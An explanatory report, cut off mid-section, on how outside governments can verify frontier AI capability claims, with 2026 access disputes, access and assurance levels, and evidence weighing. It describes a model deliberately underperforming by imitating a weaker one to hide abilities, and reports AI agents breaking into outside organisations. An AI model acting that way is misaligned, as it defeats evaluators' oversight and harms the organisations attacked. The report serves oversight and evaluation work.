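# What an outside government can verify about dangerous AI capabilities, from company briefings to hands-on testing

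## Who was shown what in 2026, and the four kinds of access

The companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and tell governments what they found. An outside government, one that neither built the model nor controls the company that did, has to decide how much to believe. It might get a meeting, a copy of the company's test results, a chance to run its own tests on the company's servers, or a look at the model's inner workings. What it can verify depends largely on which of these it gets. In 2026 even close allies of the United States, where the leading companies are based, could not count on getting the access they wanted.

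In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it described as better than most humans at finding security vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave it to twelve US technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to another 40 organisations that it did not name. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes what access European governments had. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, ran its own tests and published an assessment within about a week of the announcement. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, learned something about how the model works from conversations with Anthropic, but could not test it. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that Politico asked, only the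 BSI confirmed even that much. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was in dialogue with Anthropic under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers, but did not say whether the dialogue covered Mythos or whether the Commission had access to the model.

Accounts differ on why the UK got the model and the EU did not. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the EU's AI Act, told Politico that the law did not apply because Anthropic had not put the model on the European market. That is true, but it does not explain why the UK, which had no such law, got the model. The Decoder points to staff and money instead. AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and it had tested at least 16 models. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, had more than 125 people but had struggled to hire and had no comparable testing record. This explanation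 fits the events of April better than those of the following autumn, when AISI's access was suddenly in doubt even though its skills had not changed.

### May to October

The Commission spent the spring asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament that the talks had not secured it, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She also said that her office's analysis had found significant capabilities in the model. Without access, the office can only have based this analysis on what Anthropic and outside testers had told it or published, so her statement should not count as independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim. Anthropic had declined to appear at the hearing, citing short notice.

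OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, took the opportunity to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. Politico reported on 11 May that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's discussions with the Commission, had made the offer in writing and said that the company had begun to contact EU member states as well. He presented the offer as help with defending Europe's institutions and utilities. Using a model to patch one's own systems is different from testing its developer's claims about it, and an official who accepts an offer of "access" should find out early which of the two it allows.

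In June Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Astra alongside Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. This was five months after the April announcement, and Mythos 5 was a different model from Mythos Preview, which AISI had tested in April. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners three months before ENISA received it, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) noted.

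In the meantime, 30 members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission demanding access for ENISA, and the Commission's powers under the AI Act had come into force. The Commission has not said whether either of these influenced Anthropic.

Two weeks later the trouble reached London. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays the reason that a senior US official gave: the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, "because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have gone along with it. It did not give AISI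 its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.1, and said that only a set of US organisations could use it. (Earlier in the year the US government had gone further and blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.)

The request lasted 17 days, at least in public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the Reuters version, for which neither the White House nor the companies had commented. The UK's AI minister confirmed the change a day later in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), which describes weeks of work with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI before release. He also said AISI was evaluating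 the latest generation of models. The only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and he did not mention Mythos 5.1.

### Four kinds of access

Officials, companies and journalists used the word "access" for at least four different arrangements. Telling them apart requires a few technical terms.

A model's *weights*, also called parameters, are the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it by training it further. Developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an *API* (application programming interface).

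*Safeguards* restrict customers' access to a model's dangerous capabilities. They include training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, filters that block certain inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts. Safeguards protect the public, but they also interfere with testing. If a model refuses to write an attack on a piece of software, the tester still does not know whether it could have written one. Developers therefore sometimes give testers a *helpful-only model*, a version without the refusal training. Turning the filters off as well shows the tester more of what the model can do.

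Even then, a poor result may be the tester's fault. *Elicitation* is the work of bringing out a model's best performance through better prompts, software tools, more computing power or further training. Weak elicitation can lead to a *false negative*, a test result that misses a capability the model has. An official who reads that a model failed a task therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed.

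With these terms the four kinds of access are easy to state.

- In a *briefing*, the developer tells or shows officials what the model does, and the officials do not operate it. A live demonstration by company staff is still a briefing. The BSI's conversations in April were of this kind.
- In a *developer-run evaluation*, the developer designs a test, runs it and reports the result. Governments can usually read such results in the long document, often called a system card, that a company publishes with a new model.
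- With *API access*, the government's own testers choose the inputs, send them to the model on the developer's servers and see the outputs.
- With *weights access*, the testers can examine or retrain the model's parameters. They may hold a copy, or they may work on the developer's systems without ever taking the weights away.

The most important distinction in practice is between developer-run evaluations and API access, because API access is the first kind of access that lets someone other than the developer choose the questions. The Commission could not get API access for most of 2026.

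### The model, information about it, and time

The term "API access" only partly describes the access a government has. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) splits access into three parts: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the tester has.

They use an older three-colour scale for access to the model itself. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes including the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Grey-box access adds partial access to the inside. For example, the tester may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, or may *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on data the tester chooses. White-box access gives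 the tester a full view of the model, including its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (which show how a small change in a number inside the model would change the result), and lets the tester retrain it towards any goal.

Deeper access helps testers detect rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A black-box tester who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. If the answer is short and fixed, a tester with log-probabilities can read the one-in-a-thousand chance directly. The difference matters in practice because an attacker with a script can make far more than 1,000 attempts in a weekend.

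The second part is information, which Charnock and colleagues sort into four groups: training data, the way the company deploys the model, its internal evaluations, and its safeguards. The company can disclose more or less in each group. For internal evaluations, a minimal disclosure is an assertion without supporting evidence. For example, OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A more detailed disclosure describes the methods, with sample sizes and margins of error. The most detailed includes full reports and transcripts, from which a tester could work out whether a low score came from a weak model or too little effort in testing.

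Outside testers also differ in how much time they get. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, got about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model act as an agent, or re-run what failed. But if the window is long, the developer may keep changing the model during testing, and the version that ships may not be the one the testers saw.

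From these three parts the paper builds three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it through an API; use helpful-only versions and checkpoints (versions saved during training); read the chain of thought; switch filters on and off | Topics in and left out of the training data; the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); assertions about internal tests; a list of safeguards with data on their performance | At least 20 business days |
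| AL2 | Fine-tune it without restrictions; change how it selects its output; see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Tool configurations and run-time settings; a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | See all activations and gradients; fine-tune towards any goal; inspect the filters directly | A breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

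The levels follow three phrases in the Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access, a term that can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model and AL2 for a significant jump in capability. They suggest AL3 for larger jumps where the decision to release depends on the result, or for cases where privacy-preserving tools make white-box access safe. They think companies could offer AL2 today without much risk to their secrets. When they wrote, no outside tester had yet tried white-box access to a closed model.

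AL1 is a demanding minimum, despite the paper's label of "minimal information". It calls for a helpful-only model, filters that the tester can switch off, and four full working weeks, which is more time than the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. The levels are one group's reading of a vague text, based on what companies had made public, as the group admits. Still, they give an official a list of things to ask for, which the Code does not.

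The levels only partly match the four kinds of access. AL1 is API access on favourable terms. AL2 includes some weights access, since fine-tuning changes the parameters even when they never leave the developer's servers, and AL3 is full weights access. A briefing or a developer-run evaluation falls below AL1, even if the company also gives the government every internal report, because the government never gets to use the model itself. The paper questions whether one part of access can replace another. It argues that some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from outside, even for a tester who has the complete training data. But one part can partly make up for another. For instance, log-probabilities let a tester with little time get firmer results from fewer runs.

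ENISA's tests can't be placed on the scale yet. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, as The Next Web pointed out, so nobody outside can tell whether the safeguards were on. The length of the tests and the documents that came with the model are also unknown. ENISA's access could be close to AL2 or well below AL1.

### Who can compel access

On paper, the EU can compel access. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the three relevant articles: Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents, Article 92 lets it run its own evaluations and Article 93 lets it request corrective measures. These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it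 is based. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) called this remark new in connection with specific incidents.

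Article 92 covers testing. As the EU adopted it in 2024, it lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the documents obtained under Article 91 are insufficient. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request access through an API or by further technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The article does not mention weights, so a company could dispute whether "further technical means" includes them.

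As far as the public record shows, the Commission had not used Article 92 by early December 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which gives the view of the providers his firm represents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents from both companies had broken into outside organisations over the summer. According to the summary in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in late November the Commission was questioning the two companies about safety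 incidents. These steps could lead the AI Office to the first ground of Article 92, but they don't show whether it will get there.

ENISA's tests are not a counterexample. The Next Web described the Mythos arrangement as voluntary. It also presented the tests as an early case of the Act being applied and cited Article 55, but that article sets out duties for the providers of the riskiest models.

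Three things limit the European power in the cases where an official would most want to use it. First, as Caroli points out, a company that keeps its strongest model for itself and a few American partners may not be offering it in the EU at all, so a threat to recall it would have no force. EU guidelines do count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there, so whether such a model is covered is open to argument. Second, lawyers contend that the Act exempts research, including the testing phase in which the summer's incidents occurred. Third, the unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Martino Lena thinks this access is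 necessary but insufficient, because the companies would still choose what "safe" means and when to stop testing.

The UK has no such power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation. Access therefore depends on goodwill, which can fail when the developer's own government objects. In September, a request from Washington, with no published order behind it, was apparently enough for Anthropic to hold a model back.

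The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in British law, with the lack of statutory powers for model access second and the lack of independent verification of safety claims third. It also conceded that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British statute would therefore probably have to work as the European one does, by setting conditions for selling in the country, and it would have the same weakness over models that nobody is selling.

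The government had not published a reply to the committee by early December, but ministers usually take about two months. Their statements before the report were noncommittal. In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, the day before the White House request became public, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October he announced work on incident response, cyber defence and ways to verify claims about AI systems, but he proposed no power to demand a model.

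## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

Even a government that gets the access it wants has to know what it is testing for. A company might warn that "this model is dangerous at hacking", but no test can confirm or refute that. Hacking covers many different tasks, the warning leaves out who is using the model and with what tools, and "dangerous" is partly a judgement about the world outside the model.

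*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, separates capability from harm. A capability is what the model could contribute to someone's misuse. The harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user wants and what the filters catch. Testers can measure the capability, but an official who wants to know about the harm should also ask people who know the likely targets, such as the engineers who run a power grid.

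A version of the hacking claim that testers could check might read like this (the details are invented):

> On 1 December 2026, version 3.2 of the model took administrator control of a simulated company network in 12 of 20 attempts. It worked as an agent with standard hacking tools and its filters off. Nobody defended the network or helped the model, and each attempt had a budget of $200.

The *task* now has an end state that a tester can look up in the network's logs. It is also deliberately narrow. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year of testing, reports that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is a poor guide to the others. A government that cares about several areas therefore needs a separate claim for each.

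The *conditions* include the user, the tools, the budget, the defences and the safeguards. *FUSE*, for example, assumes an adversary who has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, can query a commercial API repeatedly and has no laboratory. A model that helps a professional only a little might help this person a lot. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, tells testers in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), to define what they are measuring before they start. It also tells them to record the model version, the settings, the reasoning effort (how much the model "thinks" before answering) and whether the safeguards were on.

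The *success rate* needs care because it can be honestly counted in several ways. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A company could report either 10% or 65%. The 65% figure is relevant if an attacker can keep trying, but if the first failure would set off an alarm, the relevant figure is 10%.

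The *version* and the *date* matter because developers update models, sometimes without changing the name. Even an unchanged model can become more capable in practice. AISI cites the release of new third-party agent software as a reason to test again, since better software can bring out abilities that earlier testers missed.

It is best to write all this down before anyone has seen a result. AISI drafts its methods and the headline claims it expects to make before it receives a model, a practice known as preregistration. A government without AISI's staff can still write its own version of a company's claim, send it to the company before the meeting and ask whether the company endorses it. It shouldn't expect the company to have done this already. When the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it said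 consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

### Seven kinds of claim

Claims about dangerous capabilities come in at least seven kinds, and they need different evidence. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can take over this test network | One sound example settles it |
| Success rate | It takes over the network in 60% of attempts | Repeated attempts under the same conditions, with every failure counted |
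| Comparison | It succeeds more often than last year's model, or than a professional with two days to spend | The same tasks, tools and scoring for both sides |
| Ceiling | It cannot take over a network that has active defenders | Failed attempts by skilled testers, which never settle it |
| Strength of safeguards | Customers cannot get the public version to help with an attack | Failed attempts to get round the safeguards, which never settle it |
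| Identity | The model that officials tested is the one customers use | A technical comparison of the two |
| Completeness | The company has no stronger model | Records and inspections, as in arms control |

In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as better than most humans at finding vulnerabilities. To check that comparison, an official would have to know which humans Anthropic meant and how much time they had. AISI lists other details that affect a human baseline, including whether participants could use the internet and whether they had any incentive to do well.

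Claims about safeguards are easy to confuse with ceiling claims. When a company tells officials that its model "won't help with cyberattacks", they may take this to mean that the model can't. But if someone steals the weights and trains the model to stop refusing, it will still have any capability that the refusals blocked.

### One success and a thousand failures

The claim that the model can take over the test network is true if the model has done so once, even if the company showed officials only the best of a thousand runs.

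The example must be sound, meaning that the model did the task without being given the answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models can score highly without solving anything, for instance by finding a solution file in the test environment or looking up the answers online. One success also doesn't show how reliable the model is. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". An official using this definition needs a success rate as well as an example.

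Failures can't settle a ceiling claim, because they cover only what the testers tried. Weak elicitation can make a capable model fail, and even after 1,000 failures there are approaches nobody has tested. The failures do show that success is rare under the conditions the testers used, and a later section explains how to calculate a margin of error for the success rate.

A model might also hide what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran 2026) gives a mathematical argument that tests of behaviour can't rule this out. A model that can draw every distinction its tester can, and some finer ones, can ignore the finer ones and answer exactly as a weaker model would, so its answers don't reveal the extra ability. A weaker model can't imitate a stronger one in this way, because it has to treat alike any inputs it can't tell apart, and a tester who can tell them apart will notice. If a stronger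 model imitates a weaker one perfectly, more effort spent on prompting it won't expose what it is hiding.

This result concerns what is possible in principle for a model that knows how its tester sees things. It is not evidence that any current model behaves this way. However, Mahran cites experiments in which researchers trained models to approximately imitate a weaker model's abilities, so the possibility is not purely theoretical.

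*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Ceiling claims can still be useful. Seth and Sankarapu (*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, 2026), who are among the stronger critics of this kind of testing, think it cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives or that its capacity to cause catastrophe is bounded. But they accept that it is often adequate for checking narrow limits on capability where the stakes are moderate.

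An official can restate a ceiling claim as a record of effort. For example, "the model cannot take over a defended network" becomes "five specialists spent three weeks and $50,000 trying to make version 3.2, with its filters off, take over a defended network, and failed". Somebody can check the second statement, but how far it supports the first depends on how good the specialists were and whether a real attacker would have more time or money.

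### How far to move on a piece of evidence

Most evidence falls short of proof, so the official still has to decide how much to change their mind. The standard tool is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The official turns their starting probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio and turns the result back into a probability.

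Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can take over the test network. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The company then gives a briefing saying that the model can do it. The official guesses that the company would give this briefing 80% of the time if the capability were real and 40% of the time if it weren't, since a flawed internal test or an overenthusiastic sales team could lead to the same briefing. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so the odds double to about 0.86, which is a probability of about 46%.

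Next, the government's own testers run the model, and it takes over the network. Suppose a model with the capability would pass this test 80% of the time, and a model without it only 2% of the time, perhaps because of a leaked answer. A pass is then 40 times as likely from a model with the capability, which raises the odds that this model has it to about 34 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the two pieces of evidence don't share a flaw. If the company supplied the test network, a mistake in the network's design could explain both the briefing and the pass, so 40 would be much too high.

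The same reasoning applies to null results, but it is easier to follow by counting models. At the earlier figure of 30%, 30 out of 100 models have the capability. If a test misses a real capability 40% of the time, 12 of those 30 fail it. The 70 models without the capability also fail, assuming the test never passes a model by mistake. Of the 82 models that fail, 12 have the capability, or about 15%. If better elicitation cuts the false negative rate to 10%, only three capable models fail, and the share drops to 3 in 73, or about 4%. Getting the share below 1% would require a test that misses no more than about 2.4% of real capabilities.

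So after a model fails a test, the chance that it has a serious capability can still be 15% or 4%, depending on how often the test misses a capability that is present. Test reports rarely include that rate, and nobody knows it precisely. Two independent tests that each miss 40% would together miss 16%, which lowers the chance from 15% to about 6%. But if the second team reuses the first team's prompts and tools, it may well miss the same capabilities, and the chance stays near 15%.

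The evidence can also conflict. Suppose the official raises the probability to 46% after the briefing, then gets a null result from the weaker test. The probability drops to about 26%, a little below where it started. The official should probably ask the company how it got its result before concluding that the company was wrong.

An official who guesses the inputs can't get a precise answer from the formula, but the exercise is still useful because it requires the official to consider how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. For a briefing, that likelihood depends on what the company stands to gain.

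### What the developer gains by saying it

If a company would give the same briefing whether or not the claim was true, the briefing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the official no evidence for or against the claim.

AI companies have reasons to exaggerate danger. A model that can break into networks sounds capable of valuable work, and alarmed governments might write rules that only a few large companies can meet. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported one specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were pure hype. It also described the company as presenting itself as the responsible one among its rivals.

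Companies have more obvious reasons to exaggerate safety, since a company that persuades officials its model is safe can release it sooner. Pressure to release models quickly also affects how companies and governments check them. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient" in which the rush to deploy, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests all favour quick checks of behaviour over deeper ones. They offer this as a reason to expect shallow checks to persist, but don't claim to have proved the mechanism. If they are right, an outside government that wants the newest models for its own industry should also be a little suspicious of its own standards.

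A company that calls its own product dangerous appears to be making an admission against interest, because companies mostly profit from seeming safe. This makes the claim tempting to believe. Courts have long given extra weight to statements that damage the person making them, on the grounds that people rarely say such things unless they are true.

The argument depends on the statement harming the company, and on the company expecting that harm when it spoke. The events of June 2026 show how much a company might lose by being seen as dangerous. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said it would have to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).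 The controls lasted until 30 June.

*Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) treats the Commerce Department's controls as a case of a company's warnings being used against it. That may be right, but *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) points out that the department never explained the controls, so they can't prove that warnings hurt the company that issues them. Stan's timeline also contains evidence that warnings may help a company by impressing investors. In the same six months, Anthropic warned of danger, withheld its strongest model, later released it, and filed to sell shares to the public.

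In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that the cynical reading is plainly false. He says that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. He also shows that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

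This is good evidence that Amodei means what he says, but much weaker evidence about any particular model. His sincerity makes a lie less likely, though the official also has to worry about mistakes. Someone can fear superintelligence and still overrate his company's latest product, and a person who has expected dangerous AI for over a decade may be quicker than others to see it in an ambiguous test result.

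An admission therefore deserves some extra belief, in proportion to what the company loses by making it. A company loses very little by saying "Our model is frighteningly capable." If it says "Our filters failed against this attack, and we are delaying the launch by two months," it loses two months of sales and gives officials something specific to check.

Once a company produces a sound example to support an existence claim, its motives don't matter much. They matter most for ceiling claims, where the company has the strongest interest in a favourable answer and no test can settle the question.

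A company's refusal to cooperate can also be evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that AI auditors should do as financial auditors do and draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without adequate justification. This inference holds only if the company had no other reason to refuse. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September at the White House's request, so the refusal was hardly evidence about the model.

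### How much rests on the company's word

Brundage and colleagues also propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for rating how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels cover the company as well as its models. They differ from the similarly named access levels AL1 to AL3 of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what a tester can see and do. Brundage and colleagues designed the assurance levels mainly for private auditors, but an outside government can use them to interpret an auditor's report or to place its own tests on the scale, by looking at what the auditors or testers still take on trust.

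| Level | Typical audit | What the auditors still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, filters on and off; some internal information | Most of what the company tells them about its training and practices | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the model's internals; internal documents and staff interviews | That the parts they sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
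| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by independent teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

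The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is a null result, but a busy minister could easily read it as a claim about the most the system can do. The paper warns that an AAL-1 audit cannot detect capabilities that require sophisticated elicitation, or anything the company deliberately conceals.

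Auditors at AAL-2 re-run a sample of the company's tests, which can expose cherry-picked results. They also support an identity claim by confirming that the model they examined is the one customers use. Completeness claims require AAL-3, where auditors can track the company's use of computing power closely enough to notice a large undeclared training run. Detecting small hidden runs would require AAL-4, which the authors compare to the verification of arms control treaties.

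*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reviews the assurance levels and other auditing schemes and finds that none of them, including the top level, checks how well a company's staff understand what they have built. An engineer who doesn't understand a system can sign a false statement about it while believing it is true.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given some investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought that if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they called both dates uncertain. Until then, if a company tells a government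 that it has no stronger model, the government is mostly taking the company's word for it.

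## Judging a briefing or a demonstration

In April 2026 most officials had only Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview to go on. Besides publishing that account, the company briefed the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. An official who can't operate the model can still learn a good deal from a briefing or a live demonstration by asking six questions:

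1. Who chose the task?
2. Who knew the answer beforehand?
3. How many attempts did the company discard?
4. How much did people help?
5. Which model ran?
6. What is left that an outsider can check?

A company that chooses the task will choose one its model does well. The demonstration then shows that the model can do that task, but is little evidence that it can do similar ones. Officials can avoid this problem, without access to the model, by bringing their own task. For example, they could give the company's staff two copies of a small program, one with a planted security flaw and one without, and ask for a report on each. The clean copy tests for false alarms. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Lie cite research on similar models, which found that AI that detects nearly every real flaw also reports plausible flaws in correct code. Suppose a model reports a flaw in 90% of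 flawed programs and 80% of clean ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so a report is hardly evidence of a flaw. If the model reports a flaw in only 5% of clean programs, the ratio is 18.

In this test, only the officials know the answer. If the company's staff know it, they can steer the model towards it, perhaps without meaning to. If the answer is on the internet, the model may have memorised it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux. This is partly why they turned to *zero-days*, or previously unknown flaws. Critics' tests can have a similar problem. Schneier and Lie mention that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. That is evidence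 against Mythos Preview being far ahead of other models, but it is weaker because Aisle already knew that there was something to find.

Discarded attempts don't weaken a claim that a model can do something, but they change what the claim means in practice. Anthropic's best-known example from April is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50. But Carlini and colleagues had made about a thousand runs, at a total cost of just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. An attacker looking for a similar flaw should therefore expect to spend closer to $20,000, although the other runs also produced several dozen lesser findings. Anthropic published both figures, but an official who hears only the smaller one in a briefing should ask for the other.

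How much human help a model needs affects who could misuse it. If an expert has to point it to the right part of a program, it is mainly useful to experts. In Anthropic's tests, the model received a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. Simple software assigned each run a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most promising. According to Carlini and colleagues, people gave no further help in almost all cases. They also say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for a working attack in the evening and had one by morning. Complete logs of those sessions would let an outsider check how much the engineers contributed. In a live demonstration, an official with no security training could dictate the requests.

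Officials can easily forget to ask which model ran in a demonstration, because its name is usually on the screen. But the company could be running a stronger internal version, or one with special tools. The same problem affects published totals. Anthropic's running count of flaws combines those found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, so nobody outside the company can tell how many Mythos Preview found. Officials should at least get the exact version in writing, so that a later test can use the same one.

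### What a demonstration leaves behind

If officials have nothing to check afterwards, they mostly have to take the company's word for the answers to the other questions. For example, staff might have the model attack a simulated network that they built. The model takes control within 20 minutes, and the officials leave with only the slides. They would have seen the same thing if the staff had rehearsed the attack, left a password where the model would find it, or played a recording.

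An independent expert can confirm the OpenBSD flaw without trusting Anthropic. OpenBSD's source code is public and its developers have released a fix, so the expert can compare the code before and after, and check that the flaw was real and had been there for 27 years. The fix doesn't show that Mythos Preview found the flaw, or that it worked alone. A very good human researcher could have found it, though that becomes harder to believe as the number of confirmed flaws grows.

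Software suits this kind of evidence unusually well. Automated tools can reliably detect many memory errors, and a proof that a flaw exists can be tested on an isolated computer. In biology, the equivalent proof might be a working pathogen, which nobody should ask a company to produce.

Even in software, outsiders could not check most of the April claims at the time. Anthropic said in its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of high-severity flaws. The head of the company's red team, which tests its models by using them to carry out attacks, told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details, acknowledging that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They were right to do so, since publication would have helped attackers,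 but it left the public with what Schneier and Lie called a "highlight reel". Anthropic published 15 hash commitments instead of the details.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash commitment lets a company fix the content of a document now and reveal it later. It works like this:

1. The company writes the document, such as a report on a flaw with instructions for reproducing it.
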